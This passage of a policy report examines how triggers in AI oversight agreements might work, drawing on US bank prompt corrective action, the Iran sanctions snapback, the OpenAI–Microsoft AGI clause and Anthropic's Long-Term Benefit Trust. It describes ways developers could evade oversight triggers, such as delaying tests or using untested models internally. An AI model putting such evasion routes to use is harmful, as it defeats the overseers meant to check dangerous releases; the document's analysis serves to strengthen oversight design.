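Missing a deadline permanently ended Bristol's obligation, whereas an overdue AI test normally leaves the trigger in place. But the developer may use or sell the model in the meantime, and a new model may have replaced it by the time the result arrives. Auris's shareholders could hope at best for compensation years later, but such compensation would do little for the victims of a disaster.

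The agreement can forbid release without a test result and also treat an overdue test as a crossing of the threshold until a result shows otherwise. The independent laboratory could grant extensions for delays that weren't the developer's fault, including those the overseer caused. The deadline should run from an event that the developer can't easily postpone, such as the first use of the model by its own staff. If it runs only from public release, the developer can use an untested model internally for as long as it likes.

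## Triggers that bind the overseer: bank capital rules and the Iran sanctions snapback

A developer can keep a trigger from firing by putting off the test, but even a trigger that fires is useless if the overseer does nothing. Doing nothing is often easier because the backlash to acting is immediate. A regulator that closes a bank angers its owners, staff and local politicians, and critics may say the bank would have recovered. If the regulator waits, the bank might recover, or it might fail after the responsible official has moved on. Unlike a lender that waives a breach, a regulator that waits is risking other people's money.

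American banking law requires the regulator to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231, on Iran's nuclear programme, instead provided that sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

### Prompt corrective action

Many American banks and savings institutions failed in the 1980s, and regulators had often foreseen the problems. In its 1991 report *Bank Supervision*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined 72 cases and judged that regulators should have taken stronger measures in 37. In some of these cases, the banks knew what was wrong but hadn't fixed it.

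Congress responded that December with a system called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five tiers by capital, roughly what would be left for a bank's owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays insured depositors when a bank fails. The table shows the ratios in force during the 2008 crisis, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Regulators have since raised some of them.

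| Tier | Total capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 (mainly shareholders') capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, share of all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | Bank must submit a recovery plan and limit its growth |
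| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Regulator must impose at least one measure from a list |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank has to pass all three tests to count as adequately capitalised, and failing any one drops it a tier. A separate test puts a bank in the bottom tier if its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, is 2 percent of its assets or less.

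*Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* requires some actions and leaves others to the regulator's discretion. An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to rule on it. The bank can't expand its assets or open a branch until the regulator accepts the plan. Once a bank is significantly undercapitalised, the regulator must choose at least one measure from a long list that includes making the bank sell shares, shrinking it and dismissing its executives. The law presumes that the regulator will use certain measures, such as a forced share sale or merger, unless the regulator determines that they wouldn't help.

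When a bank becomes critically undercapitalised, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who winds the bank up, or a conservator, who runs it. It may take another course only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees and the regulator documents why that course is better. This permission lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is if the heads of both agencies certify that the bank is viable, which they can do only if it is solvent, is following its plan, has sound or improving earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans.

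The law therefore allows waivers but makes them hard to grant or keep. A regulator that can't decide must eventually close the bank. Officials also risk scrutiny if they don't act, because an inspector general must review the regulator's work whenever a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, now $50 million. An AI agreement could copy the waiver rules almost word for word by requiring a second body's consent, a written reason and an expiry date for any waiver.

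### What happened in the 2008 crisis

Few banks failed between the mid-1990s and 2007, so the financial crisis was the first serious test of the capital rules. GAO counted 569 banks that fell below the adequate capital level between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 46 dissolved with little or no loss to the fund. At the end of the period, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and only 30 were open and neither.

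Another 25 banks failed without ever registering as undercapitalised. Their failures cost the fund a median of 29.1 percent of their assets, compared with 27.7 percent for banks that had gone through corrective action. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower with corrective action, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison is weak because one group has only 25 banks, and it can't measure any effect on banks that stayed out of trouble. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and regulators said the law helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to hold off.

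The inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, in *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), found that regulators had generally followed the law and promptly closed the 117 critically undercapitalised banks, so disobedience by regulators doesn't explain the losses. Judged by reported equity, regulators also closed banks earlier than before. One quarter before failing, the median bank reported equity of 1.76 percent of its assets, compared with minus 1.03 percent for banks that failed between 1980 and 1994. Yet the estimated loss to the fund was 25 percent of failed banks' assets, up from about 21 percent in the earlier period.

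When advisers valued the assets of 190 failed banks, the median valuation was 36 percent below the figure on the books. A bank that reports assets of $100 million and debts of $98 million is exactly at the 2 percent closure threshold. If its assets would sell for only $64 million, it is already $34 million short of covering its debts. The valuations assumed an immediate sale in a depressed market, so they probably overstate how wrong the books were. But an error a tenth as large would still wipe out the 2 percent of capital that the threshold was supposed to protect.

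### Why a lagging variable defeats an automatic rule

Reported capital is one of the last things to change when a bank gets into trouble. First the bank makes careless loans, perhaps too many of them to property developers. The loans are profitable for a while, so capital may even rise. Then borrowers stop paying, but capital doesn't fall until the bank records the losses, and managers have some influence over when that happens.

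A rule based on capital binds the regulator only at the end of this sequence. Until then, the regulator decides for itself whether to act, an arrangement that had failed in the 1980s. GAO found that of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and 2010, regulators had put more than 80 percent on a watch list within the two years before failure, at a median of 631 days beforehand. The accounts also showed warning signs in early 2008, when bad loans were 4.5 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.25 percent at healthy ones.

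Regulators often didn't act on these warnings. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before they failed. According to the inspectors general, examiners often said that a bank's apparent strength, as shown by its earnings and capital, limited what they could do about its risks. Regulators had struggled with the same problem in the 1980s and early 1990s.

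Congress had tried to cover the earlier stages too. A companion section of the 1991 law dealt with management, lending standards and other matters besides capital, but a 1994 amendment gave regulators wide discretion over when to use it. The part of the law that compelled action was triggered too late. The companion section could have been triggered in time, but regulators seldom used it, and the FDIC did so only twice between 2006 and 2010.

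The tiers are also designed for a bank that moves down them one at a time. Of the 270 banks that failed after corrective action, 40 percent were already in one of the bottom two tiers when they first entered the process, too late for the milder measures to work. An AI model could similarly pass two thresholds between tests. A developer and overseer who want graduated safeguards need to test often enough to detect each threshold before the model passes the next, or prepare the next set of safeguards in advance.

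In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers based on measures such as the quality of a bank's loans. Of 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted some change to the system. But additional triggers would be harder to design and would sometimes force regulators to intervene in healthy banks. The regulators considered the idea but didn't adopt it, according to *Bank Regulation*, GAO's preliminary review of the 2023 bank failures.

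### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), its deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to over $200 billion in March 2022. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds. Interest rates then rose from 0.25 percent to 4.5 percent by December 2022, and the bonds lost much of their market value.

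Reported capital barely reflected this, because a bank that intends to hold a bond until it matures can generally keep it on the books at about what it paid. GAO points out that SVB and Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, both had strong capital measures in 2022. In testimony to a Senate committee, the economist Paul Kupiec argued that SVB was probably insolvent by early March 2023 if its assets were valued at market prices (Kupiec, 2023).

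On 8 March, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. Requests for another $100 billion followed on 10 March, and California's regulator closed the bank. Ninety-four percent of deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to hurry. A timetable that allows 45 days for a plan and 90 days for closure was too slow for a two-day run. The FDIC later estimated the loss to its fund at about $16.1 billion.

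Supervisors had known about many of the weaknesses. GAO found that they had identified concerns at SVB and Signature as early as 2018 but had issued no enforcement actions. The Federal Reserve and its San Francisco branch supervised SVB but didn't lower its overall rating until August 2022. They then planned an informal agreement requiring improvements but hadn't issued it when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's own review, summarised in a press release (Federal Reserve, 2023), also concluded that supervisors didn't do enough about the problems they found.

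A different threshold made this worse. The Federal Reserve assigned banks with more than $100 billion in assets to a larger and more specialised supervision team. SVB first passed that size in December 2020, but the rule used a four-quarter average, which didn't pass $100 billion until June 2021. Officials could see the change coming but held back, partly because they didn't want to seem to be applying the stricter standards early. The new team wasn't fully staffed until August 2022. Until the transfer, supervisors planned their work using a model designed for small banks. Under that model, the recommended time for SVB in 2019 was 4,870 hours, of which 50 were for liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals.

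People can therefore use a threshold that guarantees strict oversight above a certain level to argue for relaxed oversight below it. An AI overseer should be able to hire staff and get access to a model as soon as the developer forecasts that the model will cross a threshold, even if the overseer only gains the power to delay the release later.

GAO has since asked Congress to consider requiring triggers that don't depend on capital. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, GAO has also urged the FDIC to rotate certain staff between banks so that long acquaintance doesn't compromise their independence. Rotation would suit AI evaluators too, although each new evaluator would need time to learn the developer's systems.

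### When the trigger reads a market price

If a bank's accounts lag, a regulator might prefer to watch its share price, which responds to bad news within minutes. But Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott found in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010) that the price reflects the action traders expect from the regulator as well as the bank's condition.

Suppose that traders know whether a bank is sound or troubled but the regulator doesn't. In this invented example, a share is worth $60 if the bank is sound and $40 if it is troubled, without intervention. The regulator wants to leave a sound bank alone, but it can replace the managers of a troubled one, which would raise the value of each share by $20.

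1. If traders expect no intervention, the price is $60 or $40 and shows exactly which kind of bank it is.
2. The regulator notices this and promises to intervene whenever the price is below $50.
3. If a troubled bank's shares trade at $40, intervention will make them worth $60, so traders buy and the price rises.
4. If the shares trade at $60, the regulator stays away and they are worth only $40, so traders sell. No price is consistent with the rule.
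5. If the regulator drops the rule and traders expect it to help troubled banks anyway, shares in both kinds of bank trade at $60, and the price no longer tells the regulator which one needs help.

The price would have been informative if nobody had planned to use it, and it can still help a regulator that has fairly good information of its own. If an examination shows that the shares would be worth between $30 and $50 without a rescue, the regulator can infer from a price of $60 that the bank is troubled and that traders expect one. Bond and his co-authors conclude that market prices and the regulator's own information are complements, so a regulator can't use prices as a replacement for inspections.

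If intervention hurts shareholders, as closure usually does, pessimism among investors could trigger it even at a sound bank. Suppose such a bank's shares are worth $60 without intervention and $40 with it. Under the same $50 rule, a price of $60 would prove correct because it triggers no intervention, but so would a price of $40, because it triggers the intervention that lowers the shares' value to $40.

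An AI overseer would face the first difficulty if it relied on a betting market about whether a new model will cause a serious accident. If it promised to delay the release whenever the market put the chance above 10 percent, traders who thought the model was dangerous would expect a delay and therefore no accident, so the odds might stay low. The overseer would do better to have traders bet on what would happen if the release went ahead, although the organisers could settle those bets only if it did.

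### The snapback in Resolution 2231

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and lifted its own sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal, but restoring sanctions would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

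The drafters got around this by reversing the question put to the vote:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance by another party.
2. The Council must then vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes a resolution to do so, the Council's president has to.
3. If the Council doesn't adopt such a resolution within 30 days of the notice, the old sanctions return.

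Under the usual procedure, Russia could veto a resolution to restore the sanctions even if the other fourteen members voted for it. Resolution 2231 made restoring the sanctions the default, so the United States, Britain or France could bring them back by vetoing a resolution to keep them lifted, even if the other fourteen members supported it.

A state with the right to give notice can trigger the snapback if it believes the deal has been breached, without relying on a measurement. International inspectors monitored Iran's programme, but the resolution doesn't require them to declare a breach. The drafters therefore didn't have to foresee every way of breaking the deal, and the important choice was which states could give notice.

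That question came up in August 2020. The United States had withdrawn from the deal in 2018 but gave notice anyway, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the Council's president declined to proceed. The United States declared the sanctions restored that September, and almost every other government ignored the announcement. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

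### The snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany gave notice to start the snapback on 28 August 2025. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that by mid-June Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran then restricted inspections. The right to give notice would expire on 18 October.

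The three governments offered to postpone the snapback by up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They used the threat to seek concessions, much as a lender uses a borrower's breach. Iran reached an agreement with the IAEA on inspections in September, but the three governments considered it insufficient.

On 19 September, the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favor, nine against and two abstaining. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China for a six-month extension failed by the same count. The sanctions, including an arms embargo and a ban on uranium enrichment, returned on the night of 27 September, New York time. The European Union restored its own sanctions two days later.

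Iran, Russia and China called the notice invalid. They argued that the three European states had broken the deal themselves, partly by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023, and had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure. They also pointed out that the United States had left first, and Iran described its own breaches as a lawful response. The Europeans replied that they had never left the deal and had started the dispute procedure in January 2020. Their claim to be participants was much stronger than the American claim in 2020, but the resolution didn't appoint anyone to rule on such objections.

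Most Western governments considered the sanctions back in force, but Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, said they had no duty to apply them. On 18 October, both joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 and its restrictions had expired. Russia and China also opposed reviving the committee and expert panel that had once monitored the sanctions. In November, after the IAEA's board demanded more information about the uranium, Iran cancelled the September agreement on inspections.

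### What each design leaves open

When a bank's capital falls low enough, it is clear who has to close it, but the bank's reported capital can stay high until it is too late to save the bank. The Iran sanctions snapback could be used in response to facts that no number measured, but its terms left room to dispute who had the right to use it.

The snapback also didn't oblige anyone to act. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, but the European states didn't invoke the snapback until less than two months before their right to do so expired. They had some good reasons to wait, since they hoped to save the deal and feared that Iran would respond by expelling inspectors. A reversed default overcomes the objections of other overseers, but it can't make a reluctant one give notice. The banking law does force a reluctant regulator to act, but only on the evidence that its drafters chose.

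An AI agreement could use both kinds of trigger. A test score above the threshold would automatically stop a model's release, and only a written waiver with an expiry date could lift the stop. Any one of a few named overseers could also stop a release on other evidence, such as a serious incident, and that stop would last unless a majority voted to end it. This second route would catch some dangers the test missed. It would also let one overseer with a grudge or a commercial motive hold up a harmless model, so each stop should be short, and nobody should be able to repeat it without new evidence.

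The agreement should list the overseers who hold this right and state what would make them lose it. An arbitrator should settle any challenge within days, and the stop should remain in place until the ruling so that a developer can't escape it by objecting. The companies that supply the developer's computing should also sign the agreement and promise to suspend the model when they receive a notice, because a valid stop does little if those who must carry it out refuse to recognise it.

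## Contracts inside AI companies: OpenAI's AGI clause and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Two AI companies have put triggers that shift control into their own contracts. OpenAI agreed with Microsoft that Microsoft's rights would not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. There was no agreed way to measure AGI, and the two companies dropped the trigger in 2026, apparently before anyone had used it. Anthropic gave a group of outside trustees the right to elect more of its directors as time passed and as it raised more money. This trigger depended on a date and a sum of money, and it took full effect in 2024.

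### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing but that building a product would change its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from that statement to its apparent end almost seven years later. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

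| Date | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What would change | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Presumably the charter's definition | OpenAI | Microsoft would have no commercial rights to AGI | OpenAI |
| 2023 (as reported) | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | The same | OpenAI, but only once it could repay its early investors in full |
| October 2025 | A definition in an unpublished contract | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, research rights and share of revenue, but keep models and products through 2032 | OpenAI, by less than before |
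| April 2026 | Apparently nothing | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |

OpenAI seems to have had the sole right to declare AGI until October 2025, when it and Microsoft announced that a panel would "now" verify its declaration. OpenAI also had the most to gain from declaring AGI, so the obvious danger was that it would do so before reaching it, to escape a commercial deal. A developer under a safety trigger is in the opposite position, because it loses freedom when its model crosses the threshold.

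In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, reportedly $100 billion. This test would have been hard to apply because it required a forecast of what the systems could earn, not just an audit of past profits. If the systems earned $10 billion a year in profit, OpenAI could argue that they were able to generate $100 billion within ten years. Microsoft could reply that a rival might take the business within three.

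Profit is also a poor measure of capability. A popular but unremarkable chatbot could pass the test, and a model that could design a pathogen would fail it if the model cost too much to run at a profit. The test mainly protected investors, since OpenAI couldn't end their rights until it could plausibly pay them everything it owed. Investors can reasonably ask for that protection, but it has little to do with the charter's aim that AGI benefit all of humanity.

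On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement didn't say who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or how long they could take. The panel also had no apparent way to act until OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI had built AGI but chosen not to declare it, perhaps because it still needed Microsoft's data centres, the panel would have had nothing to verify. This arrangement adequately protects Microsoft, which only had to fear a premature declaration. An overseer concerned with safety would also need a panel that could start its own inquiry.

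The agreement also made a declaration of AGI less important. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies didn't say in the announcement who would decide which guardrails were appropriate. Verified AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to research, which the companies defined as the confidential methods used to develop models. But the research rights would expire in 2030 anyway, and they didn't cover a model's architecture or weights, which the companies did not count as research.

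Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing-power thresholds, which the companies described as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. The agreement therefore contained both a measurable trigger, computing power, and one that depended on expert judgment, the declaration of AGI.

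On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Outsiders could not tell from the statement whether the $100 billion test still applied. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

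Directions on Microsoft (2026), like Willison, took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone. They are probably right, but the announcement doesn't use the term AGI or mention the expert panel or the research rights, so part of the clause could remain in the contract.

### Why the vague definition became harder to live with

The charter's definition doesn't specify which work counts. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at 70 percent of office work, measured by economic value, but can do no manual work. If all work counts and office work makes up 60 percent of the economy, the system outperforms people at 42 percent of work and isn't AGI. If only office work counts, the system qualifies. The definition also doesn't specify whether the system has to beat the average worker or the best one.

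In 2019 the companies could leave these questions open. A vague agreement is easier to sign than a precise one, because each side can expect its own interpretation to prevail and neither expects to need the definition soon. As models improved, a declaration of AGI before the contract ended became easier to imagine, and the companies had to take the possible interpretations seriously.

The sums at stake also became enormous. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. At that rate, a one-year disagreement about when AGI arrived would be worth $20 million on a hypothetical annual revenue of $100 million, and $10 billion on $50 billion. By October 2025, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

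Other companies also had a stake in when Microsoft's exclusive rights would end. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft recalls that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the deal. An investor on that scale would want to know the end date, which was hard to predict if it depended on someone building AGI.

An expert panel could have settled a dispute, but without an agreed test, neither company could have known beforehand which of the competing interpretations the experts would choose. Microsoft stressed clarity and "greater predictability" when it announced the April agreement, and a payment that ends in 2030 provides both. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the agreement as at least the third revision since the start of 2025, so the companies had evidently found the earlier versions hard to keep.

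### A sensible replacement or a lost safeguard

The end of the clause can be seen as ordinary tidying up, which removed an argument over the meaning of a word and kept most of the commercial bargain. Dates and caps are easy to check, nobody can game them by declaring AGI early, and both companies can plan around them. OpenAI also got much of what a declaration would have given it, since Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and the payments are now capped.

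The less charitable view is that OpenAI and Microsoft bargained away a safeguard. The 2019 arrangement kept AGI out of a commercial licence, and OpenAI's charter promised that AGI would benefit everyone. If the clause protected the public, the two companies could bargain away that protection because the public was not a party to the contract. The earlier example is similar, with a developer and an overseer who both gain from a dangerous release. The companies negotiated in private over a contract that nobody else could read.

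The tidying-up explanation fits April 2026 well. By then, the clause mostly determined how much money would pass between OpenAI and Microsoft, and a date does that better than a philosophical question. The complaint about a lost safeguard is stronger for October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI. Denying Microsoft those models had been the clause's main restriction on who could exploit the most powerful systems.

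Even the original clause would have been weak protection, because it would have moved rights from Microsoft to OpenAI without requiring either company to meet safety obligations or giving any outsider the power to oversee them. The public would have benefited only if OpenAI had used its freedom well.

The clause also made both payments and access to AGI depend on a single finding that AGI had been reached. The companies could have tied the payments to dates and restricted access separately, with its own capability test. OpenAI would then have had much less to gain from passing the test, and the companies could have fixed their commercial problem without changing the access restriction.

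### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who choose and supervise the chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this pushes directors to put shareholders' finances first, while members of the public, who have no contract with the company, can't make it pay for harm that AI does to them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh the public's interests against profit but gives the public no way to make them do so. In 2023 Anthropic therefore created a trust and gave it shares, called Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of the directors.

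The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the original five after a year-long search, and Anthropic has since said that the trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. By October 2026, one seat was empty and only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity, remained from the original group. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

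Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the trust's legal design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must serve a purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, rather than named beneficiaries. They can request any information from the company that is reasonably appropriate to that purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit.

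The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust give advice and choose directors, but Anthropic's securities filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that they also get advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. That provision depends on capability, but it only gives the trust notice, so to stop a transfer the trust would have to persuade or replace directors in time.

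### Milestones of time and money

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. It was due to gain the power to elect a third on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, according to the charter text quoted in a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which examines the charter as it stood in 2024, reports that the trust gained the right to elect a second director in July of that year and a third in November. The board must therefore have made its $6 billion finding around March 2024. Because the funding condition was met first, the trust gained the right to elect a majority about two and a half years before the final deadline.

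The trust was late in filling its board seats. It was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but its choice of Jay Kreps became public only in May 2024. Trust-appointed directors did not hold a majority until 14 April 2026, about 17 months after the trust became entitled to one. That day, Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board, which then had seven members, four of them chosen by the trust.

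The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the seat was still empty on 7 October. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks ties. Throughout this period, Anthropic could accurately say that the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but the trust's appointees could not outvote the other directors.

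An AI agreement that lets an overseer appoint directors could set a deadline for filling each vacancy and name someone to fill it if the overseer doesn't. It could also suspend the chief executive's tie-breaking vote on safety matters while any of the overseer's seats is empty, so that the company doesn't benefit from a delay.

### Who can change the trust

Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Morley and colleagues list three ways to amend it:

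- The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the power to act without the trustees a "failsafe". It guards against trustees who use their power badly, but it also lets shareholders remove a trust that is working well. The required supermajority rose over time, on the theory that the company would gain experience and the stakes would grow. The table gives the figures AI Lab Watch found in the 2024 charter. A change needed the board's approval and one of the two kinds of shareholder approval.

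| Approval | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, by group | More than half of the founders' voting shares, of the earliest investors' (Series A) shares and of other investors' voting shares | 75% of the founders', 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other investors' |
| Or shareholders, all votes together | 75% | 85% |
| And the board | 75% | 75% |

The requirement for board approval may have protected the trust more than the shareholder percentages did. On a board of five, 75 percent means four votes. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of its directors would have had to vote to weaken it. On a board of seven with four trust directors, it would have taken six votes, including at least three of those four. An empty trust seat weakens this protection, which is another reason to fill vacancies quickly.

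These rules covered the charter. The trust also has its own agreement, and changing that might not require the same votes. In the charter as Anthropic had amended it in September 2026, loops found no provision that would let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

### What the 2026 public offering changed

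Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, nearly twenty times the $6 billion that had completed the trust's milestones. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with regulators that October, sets out five classes of shares.

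| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
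| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The trust kept its right to elect a majority of the directors, and Class T has no expiry date. The founders choose the rest through their single Class F share. The trust and the founders can therefore fill the whole board without public shareholders' support, and new investors who care only about profit can't vote the trust's directors out.

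The founders' share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. This condition is easy to check, and the 90 days prevent a brief gap from ending the founders' control. The trigger doesn't depend on how capable Anthropic's models are or how well the founders have managed the risks. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders.

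The offering also changed who might overrule the trust. Series A shares, which the 2024 rules counted separately, are not among the five classes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

If that is right, the people who could overrule the trust all work at the company it oversees or helped to found it. Under the group-by-group route in the 2024 charter, outside investors had to agree too. Employees could act as a check on the founders, since many presumably care about safety and know more than investors do about what is going on. But they would be voting on a proposal from their own bosses, and many will own shares that lose value if the trust's directors hold back a profitable model. A secret ballot would help, and so would a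 waiting period in which the trustees could publish their objections.

A major supplier could also press Anthropic for terms it wants without electing any directors. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered to finance some of the payments for it. It was also one of several suppliers that bought shares alongside public investors when Anthropic went public, buying about $1 billion worth.

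### The critics and the reply

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Shareholders could apparently overrule, rewrite or abolish it, and Anthropic hadn't published the details. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, also complained about secrecy just before Anthropic's IPO. However, it said the trust had enormous influence and could block important decisions.

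Morley and colleagues also mention that the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms. AI Lab Watch feared that shareholders could use this power to control the trustees. It later relayed advice that the arrangement is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules, but had not confirmed this. Even if the advice is right, the public, whom the trust is supposed to help, does not appear to be among those who can enforce it. An agreement could avoid a dispute like the Celgene holders' by naming a public official who can enforce it.

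Mowshowitz complains that the trustees look like a good-governance body, not an AI safety body. The original five included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research group on AI alignment. The four trustees in October 2026 had distinguished careers in health, security, economics and physics. A company may find such people harder to impress or intimidate, but they would probably depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

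The purpose is also very broad. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, experts point out that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

The reply is that a trust that elects most of the directors doesn't need a separate veto over every release, because directors can replace the chief executive. Anthropic says, as an example, that the trust can make sure the company's leaders have reason to evaluate future models carefully instead of rushing to be first to market. The legal form also helps, because directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to turn down a high takeover offer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have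 refused Elon Musk's very high offer just because they distrusted him with the public square.

A power to amend the trust is also defensible in principle. Anthropic argued that people rarely get a trust like this right on the first try, and one that nobody could change might entrench poor trustees for decades. AI Lab Watch itself found no major problem in the charter and thought the board requirement would do a lot to protect the trust from charter amendments. Its remaining doubts were mostly about documents it couldn't see.

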